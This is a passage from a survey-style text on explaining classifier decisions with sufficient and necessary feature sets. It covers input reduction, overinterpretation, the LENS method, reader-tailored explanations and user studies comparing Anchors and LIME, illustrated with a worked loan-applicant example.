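The weight α runs from 0, where only necessity counts, to 1, where only sufficiency counts. If the minimum is ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and the necessity gap is at most ε/(1 − α). With α = ½, neither gap can exceed 2ε.

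The researchers tried this on 20 brain scans that a network had classified as showing bleeding. The sufficient sets covered one or two areas of bleeding but never all of them. The necessary sets were larger and included at least part of every area, and the combined sets were nearly identical to them. A doctor who saw only the sufficient set could wrongly conclude that the network had missed the other areas.

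In a second experiment, a network classified whether celebrities were smiling. The sufficient set was the smile, while the necessary set also included the dimples and eyes. When the researchers removed only the smile, an image generator filling the gap consistently produced another, because the rest of the face still suggested one. When they removed the larger set, half the new faces had no smile.

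A set counts as "necessary" here if removing it returns the output to what the model gives with nothing held, even if the decision stays the same. For one brain scan, that value was about 0.64, so with a cut-off of 0.5 the network would still have reported bleeding. Removing {c, d} from B's application lowers the probability of refusal to 3/4, which is exactly the rate for all possible applicants. The set therefore passes the test, although refusal is still the most likely result.

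### Asking whether the set makes sense

Some sufficient sets look like nonsense. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from an input, as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. In one example, the input was a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The model's answer stayed the same when the question was cut to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

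They applied this *input reduction* to questions about passages, questions about pictures, and sentence pairs where the model had to decide how the second sentence related to the first. For each task, they then gave people either 200 of the original inputs or the shortened versions.

| Task | Average words left | People's accuracy, full input | People's accuracy, shortened input |
|---|---|---|---|
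| Questions about a passage | 2.3 | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| Questions about a picture | 2.3 | 76.1% | 40.6% |
| Sentence pairs, second follows | 1.5 | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| Sentence pairs, contradiction | 1.5 | 76.2% | 60.6% |
| Sentence pairs, neither | 1.5 | 55.4% | 52.7% |

The figures for passages are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers. The models' average confidence fell slightly on passages and sentence pairs and rose on pictures. When people were asked to compare the shortened inputs with random selections of the same number of words, they chose each about half the time.

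Feng and colleagues shortened only the question or the second sentence and kept the passage, picture or first sentence whole. A one-word set may therefore mean that the model needed little from the question. Running the model with an empty question would help test this.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found similar sets in images. They say a classifier *overinterprets* an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in parts that mean nothing to people. On CIFAR-10, their networks needed on average less than 5% of the pixels to reach 99% confidence. With only 5% of the pixels, the networks were slightly more confident than with the whole image, by 0.012 to 0.035 on average. Four people who tried to classify 100 such images got 19.2% right, compared with about 94% for whole images and 10% for guessing among the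 ten classes.

On ImageNet, a network needed on average 9% of an image to reach 90% confidence, and many of the pixels were near the borders. The set for a photograph of a pizza was mostly the edge of the plate and the table, and the set for traffic lights was pixels of sky.

### A fault in the model or in the masking?

Carter and colleagues argue that these sets contain real patterns in the photographs. To test this, they trained new networks on images with 95% of the pixels blacked out. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

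| Network | Original network, full images | Original network, selected 5% | New network, selected 5% | New network, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |

The new networks did almost as well as those trained on whole images, even when one type of network selected the pixels and another type learned from them. On ImageNet, a network trained on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4%, compared with about 77% for the original network on full images. If the pixels carry real information about the class, the problem lies in the benchmark and in what the networks learned from it. For example, a network that recognises pizzas by their round plates will do well on images of pizzas but mistake a pie on a round plate for one.

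But the positions of the selected pixels may encode the prediction, as they did when L2X selected single pixels. The search chose the pixels that kept the first network confident in its predicted class, and it did this for the test images too, so a new network could learn to infer that class from the pixels' positions. That would also explain why the new networks were about as accurate as the original ones. The comparison with random pixels doesn't rule this out, because random positions contain no information about the prediction.

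Other results suggest that many sets are specific to one network or one search. A ResNet18 classified its own 5% selections with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different starting point, reached 25.8% on them. The two other types of network scored 29.2% and 27.5%. For ResNet20, many selected pixels were along the bottom edge only because of how the search broke ties. Carter and colleagues reply that all the sets are sufficient for the network being explained, whichever search found them. That is correct, but it describes how the network treats a mostly blank image, and it may use a whole image differently.

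Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Their models were never trained to be uncertain about fragments, so they stay confident even when a fragment no longer contains enough information. When they trained the models further to be uncertain about shortened inputs, the average number of words left rose from 2.3 to 5.0 on the passage task, from 1.5 to 2.2 on the sentence-pair task and from 2.3 to 2.9 on the picture task. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found that training on masked inputs removed much of the apparent sufficiency on sentence pairs.

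On this view, masking exposes a real weakness in the model, but that weakness may not have affected the original prediction. Carter and colleagues offer some evidence that it does affect predictions on ordinary images. At every confidence threshold they tried, misclassified images had smaller sufficient sets than correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about their mistakes and so should have needed more pixels to reach the threshold. Randomly blanking a fifth of the pixels, in both training and testing, made the sets larger. It also raised accuracy on blurred or otherwise damaged photographs by about five or six points, but lowered it on undamaged ones by one to three points.

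The evidence supports both explanations, and both can be true of the same set. The evidence comes from older networks, so the set sizes may not apply to current models.

For a single explanation, we can at least test whether the set is an artefact of the masking. One of Camburu and colleagues' toy models scores the taste of a beer and links each adjective to the nearest aspect. In "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing", the second "amazing" describes the smell. But if we mask "smell", the nearest remaining aspect is "Tastes", so "Tastes" and the second "amazing" form a minimal sufficient set. Replacing "smell" with "aroma" instead of a blank would show that this set is an artefact, provided the model recognises "aroma" as a separate aspect.

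If a strange set stays sufficient under several realistic replacement rules, we should take it seriously as a description of the model. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs, which dermatologists had placed there because they already suspected cancer. A method that favoured sensible-looking explanations might have highlighted the skin instead and hidden the problem.

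### Repeating the search with small changes

A small change to the instance can change the explanation without changing the decision. Suppose B buys a car. The total rises from 1 to 2, and the model still refuses the loan. But the car now counts in B's favour, so only {c, d} and {c, e} still guarantee the refusal. Both sets include the default, which B's explanation could omit before the purchase. It is now essential because without it B would have exactly the 5 points needed for approval.

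Importance rankings can shift just as abruptly. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a model answered a question about which company won a free advertisement. Removing one word that hardly affected the model's answer changed "advertisement" from the most important word in the question to the least important.

The closeness threshold can matter as much as the instance. If each free feature is yes or no with equal probability, the default alone explains B's refusal at δ = 0.93, but at δ = 0.94 the explanation must include a second fact. Changing the lending rule has a larger effect. If the bank required 6 points instead of 5, B's minimal sets would be {c}, {b, d} and {d, e}, and none of the original four would still be minimal.

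The balance between sufficiency and necessity is another setting to vary. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* reports how the chosen set changes as α, the weight on sufficiency, rises from 0 to 1, for 100 cases with ten features each. With a limit of three features, the sets changed steadily. With a limit of six, they changed quickly as soon as α rose above 0, then more slowly. With a limit of nine, the sets for a linear model were stable until α passed 0.8 and then changed sharply, while the sets for an income-prediction model changed steadily. If a set stays the same only within a narrow range of α, it depends heavily on the value chosen for α, which most readers will never see.

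Search order is the easiest of these to test, because every run produces a valid explanation of the same decision. The deletion algorithm can free B's five features in 120 different orders, and each of the four minimal sets results from 30 of them. A single run in a random order therefore has a one-in-four chance of producing the explanation that leaves out the default. Finding all four sets takes about eight runs on average. For a larger model, a few dozen random orders may not find every set, but they will show which features keep appearing and which were there by chance.

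## Setting closeness for a particular reader

Applicant B's refusal has four minimal explanations. The loan model doesn't determine which one B should see, whether a loan officer should see the same one, or how many exceptions a reader can accept. Researchers have tried to settle these questions formally by adding the reader's expertise, preferences, stakes or knowledge to the definition of a good explanation.

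### Matching each step to the reader's expertise

The earliest of these attempts came from medical expert systems, programs that gave advice by chaining together if-then rules. One of them, MYCIN, advised doctors on infections. It could recommend combining an antibiotic called carbenicillin with a second drug and cite the rule behind the advice. But the rule didn't explain that the drugs are combined because they work better together. Specialists knew this, but a novice might need the explanation to understand the advice.

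Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, describe a prototype that adjusts its explanations to the user. Their text is chapter 20 of Buchanan and Shortliffe's book on MYCIN and is based on a paper from 1982. Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10, and the system's builder gives every medical concept a score for complexity and another for importance. When a user asks how one condition causes another, the program follows the chain of causes between them and mentions a concept along the way if

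expertise ≤ complexity ≤ expertise + 2, or importance ≥ expertise + 2.

The lower limit on complexity leaves out steps that the user would find obvious, and the upper limit leaves out steps that are too advanced. The importance score brings back key ideas that fall outside these limits. The program always mentions both ends of the chain and bridges any gap with a broader statement. If a link is too complex for the user, the program adds a short explanation that the builder wrote in advance. Users can ask for more detail, which raises the upper limit by 2.

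Their example is how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones. These are the steps in between:

| Step | Complexity | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| more cyclic AMP, a signalling molecule | 9 | 1 |
| more activity in the cells that break down bone | 8 | 1 |
| bone breakdown | 6 | 3 |
| high blood calcium | 3 | 8 |
| more calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 |
| calcium-based stones | 2 | 3 |

A user with expertise 3 sees only the high blood calcium. A user with expertise 6 sees four steps: cell activity, bone breakdown, blood calcium and urinary calcium. Blood calcium is too simple for the second user but is shown because it is important.

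Wallis and Shortliffe show the results for only a few settings, but we can apply their rule to all ten:

| Expertise | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps mentioned | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

As the user's expertise rises, the explanation gets shorter, then longer, then shorter again. Complete beginners see as many steps as users with expertise 6, and the greatest experts are told only that the gland causes the stones. The exact pattern depends on scores that the builder chose for one simplified chain, but the rule doesn't give experts more detail in general. Wallis and Shortliffe report no test of whether users preferred the resulting explanations.

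Their method also does not adjust closeness. Each link in the chain has a certainty from 0.5 to 1, but the program does not use these values when it chooses which steps to mention. A user who needs a more reliable explanation can only ask for a more detailed one.

### Measuring what the reader can do with an explanation

A self-rating is a weak guide to what someone will understand. In the explanation game of Watson and Floridi, a reader called Alice instead shows how well she understands an explanation by predicting what the model would do. Her helper, Bob, can query the model as often as he likes. A round goes roughly like this:

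1. Alice names the decision, the outcome she wants to compare it with, and the terms in which she wants the explanation. She also lists the actions open to her, the possible reasons for the decision, how likely she thinks each reason is, and how good each action would be if that reason were the true one.
2. Bob translates the model's inputs into her terms. For a handwritten digit, he might replace pixels with curves and edges.
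3. Bob queries the model many times and fits a simpler model to its answers.
4. Alice asks what-if questions about Bob's model until she can answer them herself.
5. She updates her beliefs about the reasons and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action weighted by how likely each reason is.

The error of Bob's model relative to the original measures accuracy. The error of Alice's predictions relative to Bob's model measures simplicity, and the expected utility of the action she chooses measures relevance.

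For the loan model, Bob might offer the rule "the bank approves applicants with a steady income and no recent default". This rule is wrong for two of the 32 possible applicants, so its error is 1/16. Suppose Alice remembers only the part about defaults and predicts approval for everyone without one. She disagrees with Bob's rule about the eight applicants who have neither a default nor a steady income, so her error relative to his rule is 1/4. Her error relative to the bank's model can't exceed the sum of these two errors, which is 5/16. Here it equals that sum, because she is wrong about ten of the 32 applicants.

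Bob could reduce his own error to zero by giving Alice the full formula. A loan officer used to adding up points might then predict every decision correctly, but Alice might do worse than before. Watson and Floridi therefore see little use in a measure of simplicity that ignores the reader.

Alice can set a limit on each of the three measures. An explanation that stays within all three limits is satisfactory. If several explanations remain, and none can be improved on one measure without getting worse on another, she chooses among them.

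They illustrate relevance with their bank that lends only to white or wealthy applicants. The refused applicant can sue, which is worth 5 to her if race was the reason and −1 if it was her finances. Not suing is worth 0. She starts by thinking the two reasons equally likely. An explanation that cites race raises its probability to 0.9, so suing is worth

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 4.4.

An explanation that cites her finances lowers the probability of race to 0.1. Suing is then worth −0.4, so she does nothing and gets 0. The two explanations are equally simple, and each is wrong about one of the four kinds of applicant. Watson and Floridi conclude that the explanation about race is better because it is more relevant.

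This way of scoring relevance gives higher scores to encouraging news. At even odds, suing is already worth 2, so the applicant would have sued without any explanation. The usual measure of the value of information counts only improvements in the choice someone makes, so by that measure the explanation about race adds nothing here. An applicant with no case would benefit from learning that before she paid a lawyer, but an explanation that told her so would score 0. Even so, which facts matter to a reader depends on what she can do about them.

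Watson and Floridi consider the objection that the game demands too much of Alice, who must have precise preferences and update her beliefs perfectly. They reply that she can start with vague answers and refine them over several rounds, and that "Alice" may be a group of people working with software. The second reply weakens their measure of simplicity, because if software makes Alice's predictions, a low error no longer shows that any person understands the explanation.

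### Letting the reader rank the candidates

Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, turn part of this idea into a working method called LENS. The reader supplies two things: a threshold τ and an order of preference among the candidate sets. For a condition c, such as having a recent default, and a decision y, they define

probability of sufficiency = Pr(decision is y | c holds)

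probability of necessity = Pr(c holds | decision is y).

The probability of sufficiency is the quantity that a delta-sufficient set keeps at or above δ, so τ plays the same role as δ. A candidate is *τ-minimal* if it reaches τ and no candidate that the reader prefers also does. LENS finds these candidates as follows:

1. Draw inputs from a stated distribution and run the model on them.
2. Sort the candidates from most to least preferred.
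3. Skip any candidate if the list already contains one that the reader prefers to it.
4. Otherwise, estimate its probability of sufficiency and add it to the list if it reaches τ.
5. Report the whole list, together with the share of inputs with decision y that match at least one candidate on it.

The share in the last step is the necessity of the list as a whole, and it helps the reader choose τ. For B, suppose every feature is yes or no with equal probability and the reader prefers a set to any larger set that contains it:

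| τ | B's τ-minimal sets | Refused applicants who match at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | empty | 24 of 24 |
| 0.9 | {c} and {b, d, e} | 17 of 24 |
| 1 | {c, d}, {b, c}, {c, e} and {b, d, e} | 16 of 24 |

Raising τ makes each explanation more reliable, but the list then accounts for fewer refusals. The seven refused applicants that the list does not cover at τ = 0.9 all lack a steady income. B has a steady income, so no explanation of B's refusal can cover them.

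When several sets are the same size, another order of preference can break the tie. A loan officer who trusts the credit register more than the application form could rank the default and the second loan above the other facts, and LENS would then put {c, e} ahead of the other pairs. But if the bank chooses the order, it could instead put {b, d, e} first and leave the default out of the letter.

Watson and colleagues compared LENS with several other methods, including SHAP, which ranks features by their Shapley values. For 25 emails and 50 applicants from a German credit dataset, the best LENS set of every size from one to nine had a higher probability of sufficiency than SHAP's top features. This result was almost guaranteed, because LENS searches all the sets for the one with the highest probability of sufficiency. It still confirms that the most important features, taken together, may not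 be the most sufficient ones.

They then compared LENS with Anchors on 100 credit applicants, with τ = 0.9. Anchors missed the threshold for 14% of the applicants, while LENS met it for all of them. Anchors' default settings allow a 10% chance of missing the threshold, so its result is only a little worse than its guarantee.

The two methods also gave different explanations for film reviews. A network classified the shortened review "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" as negative. Anchors returned six of the seven words, while LENS found that either "choose" or "even" was enough by itself. Part of the difference may come from the replacement rules, since Anchors drew its replacements at random and LENS used a single placeholder. For another review, Watson and colleagues changed the placeholder to "plate" because the network classified the usual one as positive.

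For readers who want to change a decision, LENS ranked candidate changes by how hard they would be to make. For most of the 50 people drawn from the Adult census data, it found easier changes than DiCE, a method that generates varied counterfactuals.

The reader's purpose also affects which distribution to use. For a 23-year-old man with a poor credit rating, LENS suggested a highly skilled job, at a cost of 1, when it treated the features as independent. When it used a model of how the features cause one another, it suggested turning 24, at a cost of 0.07, because a change in age also affects other features. However, this example used τ = 0, so the suggested changes may rarely work.

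LENS has to consider every possible set, which is easy with ten inputs but infeasible with 40. Watson and colleagues defend this limit by arguing that people struggle to keep more than seven items in mind, so a longer explanation would be of little use. They suggest grouping the inputs first, as they did when they divided each email into ten parts, such as the sender, subject and first sentence. But they chose the orders of preference in their experiments themselves, so the results don't show whether real readers can supply useful ones.

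### What an exception would cost

A reader choosing τ or δ could start by considering how serious an exception would be. Subercaseaux and colleagues make a similar informal argument when they contrast the customer who accepts 94.9997% in place of 95% with the model's owner, who may need the full 95%.

We can make the argument more exact. Let k be the cost to the reader of taking in one more fact, and L the loss if the reader relies on the explanation and meets an exception. The best set is the one with the highest value of

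probability of the same decision × L − number of facts × k.

The rate-distortion method makes the same trade-off, but here the reader's L and k set the penalty for each fact. For applicant A, with even odds for every feature, an explanation isn't worth reading if L is less than 3.2 times k. If L is between 3.2 and 8 times k, the explanation should include the income and the clean record. If L is more than 8 times k, it should also include the savings.

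A small shortfall in probability costs the customer little. Even if an exception would cost £10,000, the difference between 95% and 94.9997% is worth three pence. The owner's cost can jump once the probability falls below the promised figure, because a letter that promises 95% is false at 94.9997% and can lead to a legal dispute.

The owner can avoid most of this problem by promising less. A letter that gives the measured probability, or a lower confidence limit if the bank estimated the probability from samples, is true whatever the original target was. An owner who needs a strictly true claim can therefore sometimes reword it instead of adding facts. An owner who has to promise certainty can't do this, and in the 1,000-feature model needs 251 facts instead of one.

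How much a reader loses from an exception to the explanation depends more on the decision at stake than on who the reader is. A customer who plans to sell a house because of the explanation may lose more from an exception than the bank would.

### When a known rule shortens the set

Readers also differ in what they know about the inputs. Suppose that nobody with a recent default has savings. B's default alone then guarantees the refusal, because an applicant with a default gets a loan only with a steady income, a car, savings and no second loan. A reader who knows that defaulters have no savings needs one fact, while a reader who doesn't know this needs two, such as the default and the missing savings.

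The same rule shortens A's explanation from three facts to two. Anyone with savings must have a clean record, so the steady income and the savings are enough.

Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, prove that taking a rule like this into account never forces the reader to accept a longer explanation. Every subset-minimal sufficient set found without the rule contains one found with it, possibly the same set. This is because a set that guarantees the decision for every combination of inputs also guarantees it for the combinations the rule allows, and we can then remove any feature that has become unnecessary.

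Using rules that link features can make an explanation much shorter. If one feature implies all the others, an explanation that lists every feature shrinks to that one. In one example, a company's program for shortlisting computer science graduates selects a student who took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic or knowledge representation. Without any rules, the explanation is that the student took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic. Since students must take probability before artificial intelligence, the explanation can leave out probability.

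Existing search methods can use such rules with one change. When we test whether a set suffices, we treat every impossible input as if it received the same decision as the instance, so it can't serve as a counterexample. Gorji and Rubin warn against treating impossible inputs as if they received the opposite decision. The set must then also rule out those inputs, which gives the longest explanations. This treatment may still seem natural when explaining an approval, because the bank would never approve an applicant who can't exist.

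They assume that a rule has no exceptions. If 5% of applicants with a default do have savings, B's default no longer guarantees the refusal. With cars at 50%, steady incomes at 50% and second loans at 10%, independently of the rest, the probability of refusal is

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.989.

This may be close enough for many readers, but someone who mistakes the usual pattern for a strict rule will think the explanation is certain.

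The theorem also doesn't extend to delta-sufficient sets, where knowing more can make the explanation longer. With even odds, B's default gives a 15/16 probability of refusal, which is enough at δ = 0.9. But a loan officer at a branch where every applicant has a steady income needs a second fact, because a default there leads to refusal in only 7/8 of cases. The probability is lower because considering only applicants with a steady income excludes many who would have been refused anyway.

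### What the reader has yet to learn

A rule about all applicants can make a smaller set of facts sufficient. Knowing something about this particular applicant doesn't change the set, but the explanation can leave out what the reader already knows.

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008; first published in 2005) defines an explanation relative to what the reader knows. An explanation is roughly a fact that the reader doesn't know for certain but that, if true, would be a cause of the event whatever else the reader is unsure about. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job but not about the danger of asbestos needs to hear how asbestos causes cancer, while someone who knows the danger but not his job needs to hear about the job.

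Applicants and loan officers differ in the same way. B already knows about the default and the missing savings, so all B learns from a letter listing them is that these two facts were enough for a refusal. An officer who knows the scoring formula but hasn't seen the file needs the facts themselves.

Halpern and Pearl also distinguish between a cause and an explanation. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a forest. If the forest burns only when both matches fall, each match is a cause, but the explanation should name both arsonists, because a reader told about only one would still need to know about the other. If either match would have been enough, naming one arsonist explains the fire.

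In later work, explanations still depend on what the reader already knows. *Towards the Role of Theory of Mind in Explanation* (2020) traces this idea from Gärdenfors through Halpern and Pearl to Tim Miller, who added explanations of why one thing happened rather than another. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives the example of a program that classifies arthropods, where a two-part explanation shrinks to one fact for a reader who already knows the other. In a similar example from *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), a bottle shatters after two people throw rocks at it. The explanation is both throws together or either one alone, depending on what the reader knows beforehand.

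These definitions concern causes in the world, while a sufficient set concerns a model's output. Applying them also requires knowing what the reader knows. A bank can safely assume that B knows about B's own savings, but not that B knows how savings and defaults are related among other applicants. If the bank wrongly assumes B knows this and cites only the default, B may think that saving money would have helped.

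A reader may also lack the words for a fact. Coste-Marquis and Marquis, in *From Explanations to Intelligible Explanations*, translate an explanation by keeping every consequence that the reader has words for. In their example, a doctor suspects that a patient's blurred vision comes from Marfan syndrome, a disease the patient has never heard of. The patient understands the terms "blurred vision", "myopia" and "hereditary", so the translation is that he has blurred vision and a hereditary disease, but not myopia. These consequences all follow from the diagnosis, but they don't explain the blurred vision.

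The same loss can affect a sufficient set. If a bank replaces "recent default" with "past payment problems", the new phrase is true of B, but some applicants with payment problems may never have defaulted and may have got loans. The explanation is easier to read but less close. Coste-Marquis and Marquis show that replacing a term with an exact definition in the reader's vocabulary loses nothing. For example, the doctor can replace "thumb sign" with "a thumb that is unusually long and flexible". The definition may be much longer than the term, so a reader without the technical vocabulary may need a longer explanation to get the same guarantee.

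### Fewer inputs or greater closeness

An expert may therefore need a shorter explanation because they know more, or a longer one because they can accept fewer exceptions. The reader's knowledge and their tolerance for exceptions are set separately. The table shows B's smallest sets for readers who know that nobody with a default has savings, and for readers who don't. Apart from that rule, every feature is equally likely to be yes or no.

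| Reader | Accepts a probability of 0.9 | Needs certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the rule | {c}, at 15/16 | {c, d}, {b, c} or {c, e} |
| Knows the rule | {c}, at 1 | {c}, at 1 |

A novice who accepts some exceptions and an expert who accepts none can get the same one-fact explanation. The novice takes it as a strong tendency, while the expert, who knows the rule, can work out that it is a guarantee. An equally skilled outside auditor who doesn't know the rule would need two facts to be as certain as the expert.

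A bank that asks readers only to rate their expertise can't distinguish these cases. It would have to ask what they already know about its applicants and, separately, how often they could tolerate the explanation being wrong.

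## What experiments show about length and expertise

Common advice is to give novices short, simple explanations and experts detailed ones. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) write that effective explanations must match their level of detail to the reader's expertise. They base this on theory, earlier studies and experience, and don't test it on readers. The advice assumes that short explanations work, that longer ones have drawbacks, and that the best length depends on the reader's expertise. Experiments have examined each assumption, but rarely together. Some measured how well people performed a task and others only how much they liked the explanation, and these two measures often give different results.

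### Do short sets help people predict a model?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested Anchors, which produces if-then rules, on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. One model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and another predicted reoffending. The students looked through ten predictions without explanations, then predicted the model's output for ten new people. They made ten more predictions after seeing one explanation and another ten after seeing two. Each student used Anchors for one model and LIME, which gives each feature a weight, for the other. They also predicted a model's answers to questions about two pictures. The two kinds of explanation were about equally short, with at most five items each.

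Ribeiro and colleagues told the students to predict only when they were very confident and otherwise to answer "I don't know". The table gives the results before any explanation and after the first one. The last column is the product of the previous two columns.

| Task | Explanation | Cases answered | Correct when answered | Correct out of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | none | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% |
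| | LIME | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% |
| | Anchors | 43.1% | 100% | 43% |
| Reoffending | none | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% |
| | LIME | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% |
| | Anchors | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% |
| First picture | none | 39.8% | 61.5% | 24% |
| | LIME | 71.5% | 57.5% | 41% |
| | Anchors | 31.9% | 93.0% | 30% |
| Second picture | none | 30.8% | 68.4% | 21% |
| | LIME | 54.2% | 76.3% | 41% |
| | Anchors | 27.3% | 98.9% | 27% |

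Students with an anchor were nearly always right when they answered. They were also faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction on the income task compared with 28.5 for those with LIME. But they answered so seldom that they got fewer cases right overall than the LIME group on every task. This was still true after a second explanation, although the gap on the reoffending task narrowed, with the LIME group getting 46% right and the anchor group 43%.

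Which result is better depends on how harmful a wrong prediction is. On the income task, the LIME group got about 28% of all cases wrong and the Anchors group got none wrong. An auditor who can look up the doubtful cases would prefer Anchors. For someone who has to predict every case, the answer is less clear. If we count each "I don't know" as a coin toss, the Anchors group would be right more often on income (72% to 66%), and the LIME group would be right more often on reoffending (77% to 62%).

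We expect readers who see one sufficient set to predict few of the model's other decisions. Suppose a reader learns that a recent default and a lack of savings guarantee applicant B's refusal. Eight of the 32 possible applicants share both facts, so the reader can predict those eight decisions with certainty but has no basis for predicting the other 24. To predict more of them, the reader needs more sets. In simulations with one of the models that predict reoffending, a randomly chosen anchor applied to 4.8% of the test cases on average, while ten anchors chosen for their coverage applied to about half.

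Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, object that the students in this study could do well by guessing the true answer, since the models were usually right, and that the "I don't know" option favours explanations that apply to few cases. In their own experiment, one model classified film reviews and the other predicted income. The models were wrong in half the cases by design, and the 32 participants, undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, had to make a prediction every time.

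Hase and Bansal used two tests. In the first, participants studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated their predictions, so any improvement should come from the explanations. In the second test, participants saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Half of the edits changed the output.

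The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two rows combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

| | Anchors | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +1.0 ± 9.6 |
| Income records | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| New inputs | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 9.1 |
| Edited inputs | +5.7 ± 7.9 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |

Anchors produced no significant improvement, but the study was too small to rule out a useful one. On income records, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 14. Only two of the study's five methods had a significant effect in any comparison. LIME had one on income records, and a method that compares the input with a similar known case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points. Even these results are uncertain, because Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons,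 and we would expect about one to reach significance by chance.

In one case where the explanation failed, a model had classified a film review as positive, and its anchor was the single word "bittersweet". An edited version had "teary" in place of that word and a few other changes, and the model classified it as negative. The anchor didn't help predict this, because a sufficient set applies only while its inputs are present. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods need to distinguish sufficient factors from necessary ones. The attention graphs of Shitole and colleagues, which helped students far more than heatmaps did, partly do this by also showing what happens when a patch is removed.

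Few later studies have tested sufficient sets on people. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, found that researchers had studied rule-based explanations less than examples or feature importance, and that few studies covered non-experts using complex models. In *Proto-lm* (2023), people predicted a language model's outputs better when given similar examples as explanations than when given a random baseline, but examples are a different kind of explanation from sufficient sets.

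The evidence suggests that short sufficient sets help trained students recognise which cases they can predict, but it doesn't show that these sets help people predict more cases correctly.

### What extra length costs

To measure how much harder longer explanations are to use, researchers have to keep people from relying on what they already know. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, did this by inventing aliens with arbitrary tastes in food. Participants saw an alien's circumstances, a list of rules describing its preferences and a set of recommended ingredients, and had to decide whether the recommendation followed from the rules. In a second version, the aliens had symptoms and the system recommended drugs.

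The researchers wrote the rules by hand to control three kinds of complexity. The list had two, six or ten lines, with up to two or up to five terms in each rule's output. It introduced between one and five new concepts, such as "windy", defined as "checking the news or coughing". The same condition could appear in one line or in several.

Nearly every increase in complexity made people slower. Additional lines and new concepts slowed them much more than repeated conditions did. Participants also seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple lines that each defined a concept for the next.

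*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) added two tasks to the original one. In one, participants made a recommendation themselves. In the other, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would change whether a recommendation was right. New concepts again affected performance more than repetition did, and this pattern was consistent across the tasks and both kinds of alien.

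The number of facts in a sufficient set therefore only partly measures how hard the set is to read. A bank could replace "recent default" and "second open loan" in B's letter with "adverse credit indicators". The letter would then list one item instead of two, but B would have to learn what the phrase means. If the bank had to define it, the letter might take longer to read.

What counts as one item also depends on the reader. Under the familiar limit of about seven items, which Lage and colleagues trace to the psychologist George Miller, a known group counts as one item. The nine letters CIAFBINSA are therefore three items for someone who knows the American agencies. A loan officer might likewise read five facts as one familiar type of applicant. The alien experiments were designed to remove any advantage from prior knowledge, so they can't show whether this happens.

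These experiments also can't show when a longer explanation is worth the extra time. Each list of rules contained everything needed for the correct answer, so longer lists had no advantage in accuracy, whereas adding a fact to a sufficient set often makes it more accurate by removing exceptions.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) gave people a more realistic task, estimating apartment prices with help from a model that used either two features or eight. Some people saw how the model combined the features, and others saw only its output. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. Seeing a model's workings also made people worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to process.

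*COGAM* (Abdul and colleagues, 2020) explains predictions with small graphs and trades length against accuracy. It measures mental effort by the number of visual pieces a reader has to take in, which the researchers calibrated against reading time. Their method mixes curves with simpler straight lines to reach a chosen level of effort. In their tests, it reduced effort without losing accuracy, or raised accuracy without adding effort. This trade-off resembles the brevity-fidelity curve of a sufficient set, with the reader's effort in place of the number of features.

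### What extra length adds

In a 2013 qualitative study of a recommendation system, Kulesza and colleagues separately varied the *soundness* of explanations, meaning how accurately they describe the system, and their *completeness*, meaning how much of the system they describe. Lage and colleagues report that completeness was important for building an accurate picture of how the system worked. Kulesza and colleagues also found that people found very unsound explanations mentally demanding and lost trust in them, so oversimplifying can make an explanation harder to use.

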